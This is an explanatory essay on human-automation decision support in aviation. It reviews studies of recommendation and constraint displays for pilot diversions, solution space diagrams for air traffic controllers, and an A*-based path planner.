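Pilots divert when they cannot reach their planned destination, for instance because of a technical failure or a sick passenger. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a tablet program that helps pilots choose another airport. They wanted pilots to reason forwards, from the facts to a choice, and suspected that a recommendation makes them reason backwards, by starting with the proposed airport and looking for objections to it.

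All four versions of the program listed nearby airports in a table, with the weather, runway details, flying time and remaining fuel for each:

- The baseline version showed only these facts, and only once an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports and marked up to three as the best. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed, and pilots could edit the criteria.
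- The continuous version was also available in normal flight, when it highlighted possible problems such as a wet runway. Once the pilot entered the type of emergency, the highlights changed. A 16-knot crosswind, for example, might matter only after an engine failure. This version never ranked or recommended airports.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

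The "AI" was a hand-tuned formula that added up weighted scores for each criterion. Zhang and colleagues argue that its many criteria would make it as hard for pilots to follow as a neural network. That is plausible, but a trained model would also make errors its designers had not planned.

The participants were 32 pilots from four German airlines, eight for each version. Most were first officers, and half had made no more than one or two diversions. Each pilot sat alone in a simulated Airbus A320, thought aloud, and dealt with three situations in the same order.

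In the first scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The program recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice meant to establish trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the program recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected participants to resist this recommendation, because four other pilots had told them beforehand that they would go to Faro or back to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with no AI support, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer.

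### The crowded airport

The third situation best tested the pilots' reliance on the program. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before they were due to land there, and the program recommended nearby Hanover. Its formula did not account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert to Hanover. When this happened in reality, Hanover ran out of space. The researchers had told the pilots that the program used only the data in the table, so the pilots had enough information to notice the omission.

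| | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Avoided Hanover for other reasons | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Only the recommendation version differed significantly from the baseline (p = .02, in a one-sided test for an increase in errors). Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support let pilots think further beyond the system's limits, but they compared each version only with the baseline. If continuous support and recommendations were equally likely to mislead pilots, a gap of six against four or wider would still arise by chance about three times in ten. Only one more pilot thought of the traffic with continuous support than with recommendations (second row of the table), which makes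 the case for continuous support look weaker still.

The highlights may be part of the reason. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, and the program marked this in red. Baseline pilots saw the same information without the colour and dismissed it as not critical. Several pilots who saw the red were drawn towards Hanover even though they knew Berlin's runway was safe. A system can therefore steer its users without recommending anything, because a warning colour implies that the marked information matters.

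### Confirming a choice and bargaining for one

Some pilots decided first and then checked whether the program agreed. This was most common in the medical emergency with the combined version, where six of the eight pilots used the recommendation as confirmation. Several had already chosen Casablanca during normal flight in case something urgent happened.

Other pilots edited the criteria to see how the recommendations changed, which Zhang and colleagues call negotiating. They did this when they disagreed with a criterion or when the program had left out their preferred airport. If it had left out their airport, they relaxed or removed criteria they considered unimportant, and took it as confirmation if the airport then appeared among the recommendations. One pilot could not get the program to recommend his choice, so he thought further about his decision. Negotiation was rare, occurring five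 times in the 48 decisions where recommendations were available.

Agreement is useful evidence only if the program could have disagreed. Suppose there are two airports to choose from, the pilot is right 80 per cent of the time, the program is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 97 per cent of the time. If the pilot can always adjust the criteria until the program agrees, the figure stays at 80 per cent. The pilot can still learn from these adjustments which criterion ruled out an airport, and if the program still disagrees after several adjustments in favour of the pilot's choice, that is a strong warning about the choice.

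In the combined version, a pilot may also accept a familiar error too readily, because the highlights that help form a plan and the recommendation that confirms it come from the same program and will miss the same things. To avoid a similar problem within the crew, one captain keeps his opinion to himself until the first officer has spoken, so that the second opinion is independent. Some pilots suggested that the program should likewise withhold its recommendation until they had decided.

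### Speed and what pilots wanted to know

After the engine failure, pilots decided 99 seconds faster with continuous support than with the baseline, and 119 seconds faster with the combined version. They decided 85 seconds faster with the recommendation version, a difference that was not quite significant at the 5 per cent level. Zhang and colleagues had expected continuous support to be slower than recommendations, but checking a recommendation evidently took up much of the time it might have saved.

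In the medical emergency, pilots were 82 seconds faster with the combined version than with recommendations alone, but this difference also fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = .073). Timing started only when pilots called up the program or switched it to emergency mode, so these figures leave out any time spent studying airports beforehand. Continuous support is useful because it moves some of the work to a quieter part of the flight, but it does not remove that work.

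In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline provided. Seventeen pilots found the recommendations helpful or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights.

Pilots asked more about what the program's figures covered than about how the program worked. Seventeen asked about coverage, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve. Only three wondered why the program had recommended a particular airport. This suggests that a system without recommendations still needs transparency, but mostly about what its information includes and means.

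### Showing the limits of the situation

Continuous support resembles ecological interface design, the approach behind the solution space diagram. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced the approach for industrial process control. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2015) describes its purpose as helping operators cope with complex systems and with events that the designers had not anticipated. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019) explains that such displays show a range of possible actions because a single optimised solution can fail when the situation violates the assumptions behind it.

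Suppose that, in the right-angle crossing from the worked example, a thunderstorm lies to aircraft A's right and the software has no weather data. An adviser that recommends a right turn is wrong. A display that only shows which headings would lead to a conflict is still correct about conflicts, and a controller who knows about the storm can use it to find a left turn. The display also lets one controller send A behind the other aircraft and another send it ahead, so the designer does not have to predict which they prefer.

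This kind of display also avoids some of the bias in the pilots' table. A blocked heading follows from the aircraft's movements and the 5-mile rule, whereas a red mark on a damp runway depends on someone's view of how much dampness matters. Designers still decide which limits to draw, so a gap in the display is safe only with respect to the limits they chose.

Controllers already use a display of this kind. TU Delft (2024) reports that in March 2024 the Maastricht control centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced LORD, a tool that builds on the Delft research and shows controllers their safe and unsafe options. Its adoption is good evidence that the display is practical, but not that it improves controllers' decisions.

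### From a display to a path planner

Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, turn the same idea into an algorithm. They observe that existing displays suit fairly simple problems, such as finding one turning point that takes an aircraft around a conflict. The displays also don't necessarily make traffic more efficient, because controllers often miss the best solution.

Suppose aircraft A, flying at 480 knots, must reach a point 80 miles ahead and may arrive up to one minute late. It can fly up to 88 miles in total, so every possible turning point lies inside an ellipse that reaches 18 miles to either side of the route at its widest. The algorithm lays a grid over this area and removes points that are too close to A for a proper turn, require a turn of more than 60 degrees, lie behind closed airspace, or would bring A within 5 miles of another aircraft on the way. The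 remaining points are the solution space.

The algorithm then repeats this from the remaining points, so that a path can have several turns. It always continues from the point with the lowest value of

flight time so far + flight time straight to the destination

and stops when it reaches the destination. This rule, known as A* search, avoids wasting time on long detours while a shorter path might still work.

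The fastest version treats moving aircraft as fixed obstacles. For each heading, it calculates where A would first come too close to another aircraft and marks that place on the map. It then excludes every point that cannot be reached from A in a straight line without crossing an obstacle. In simulations with 20 aircraft at one height, this took about 3 milliseconds per aircraft and found a path for 98.95 per cent of them. When the researchers allowed only one turning point, the figure fell to 91.25 per cent.

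Unlike a pure constraint display, the method recommends a path. But that recommendation is easier to question than a line on a solution space diagram, because the controller could see which points the algorithm excluded and would know that it chose the quickest path through the rest. The calculation is also fast enough for a controller to try changes and see the new path at once.

The quickest path may leave little more than 5 miles of separation, which the controllers in Guleria's study disliked. Zou and colleagues therefore tested a version that also rewards wider separation. With two aircraft, giving separation 80 per cent of the weight increased the average separation from 36 to 43 miles and the average delay from 5 to 23 seconds. Controllers could also add a buffer to the minimum separation.

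No controllers took part in these tests. Zou and colleagues call the method interpretable because someone can trace each step of its search. They treat whether controllers understand it as a separate question, and leave experiments with controllers to future research.

Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, showed 40 non-experts how various algorithms search for a path. Participants understood the algorithms more accurately and confidently when they saw more of the process, but some levels of detail confused them, especially when an algorithm behaved unexpectedly. In a Delft master's thesis, *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* (2021), ten participants used a rerouting display that also showed the limits guiding a path planner. They understood the planner's decisions better when they could see more of these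 limits. However, people who understand how a planner works may still not notice when one of its paths is wrong.

### What the operator has to supply

Constraint displays leave operators with more thinking to do. Borst, Visser and colleagues taught 16 students standard ways to resolve conflicts, half of them with the solution space diagram, then tested everyone without it and discarded the data from two students. Those who had trained with the diagram put more effort into their reasoning, considering several solutions and the effect on the rest of the flight. Their aircraft flew fewer extra miles in four of the five types of conflict, but these students were not significantly better at choosing a solution and tended to take longer.

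The benefits also depend on skill. Borst and colleagues warn that a novice can use the diagram mechanically, by moving an aircraft's arrow to the nearest gap. This resolves the conflict but can send a slow aircraft in front of a faster one, which the controller must then keep watching. The novice also learns little and comes to depend on the display. Zhang and colleagues think their restrained support worked because pilots already knew which information mattered, and that less expert users may need more guidance. This fits Gegoff's vehicle experiment, where extra information significantly helped students only when it came with a recommendation.

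Time pressure also limits the benefits. In the medical emergency, most pilots with continuous support checked only the first airport in the table, and they decided about as quickly as they did with the baseline. Preparation also helped less when events interrupted it. While pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, the aircraft moved, so they had to reassess their options. Before Hamburg closed, they had mostly been preparing for an urgent landing, which was not the problem they then faced. Zou's *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* also concludes that time pressure and workload may limit the value of showing how an algorithm works. Agent Mallard's planned display for live control instead gives controllers finished paths to check.

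Some problems have too many possible solutions to display in full. If an aircraft could turn at any of 200 points, a map could show all the routes with one turn by colouring the safe points. Two turns would allow up to 40,000 routes, and changes of height and speed would add many more. The order in which a controller deals with aircraft also matters, because each new path limits the choices for the next. Software therefore has to select which options to show, and an operator who sees only that selection may overlook a better one, much as some of the pilots overlooked the traffic at Hanover.
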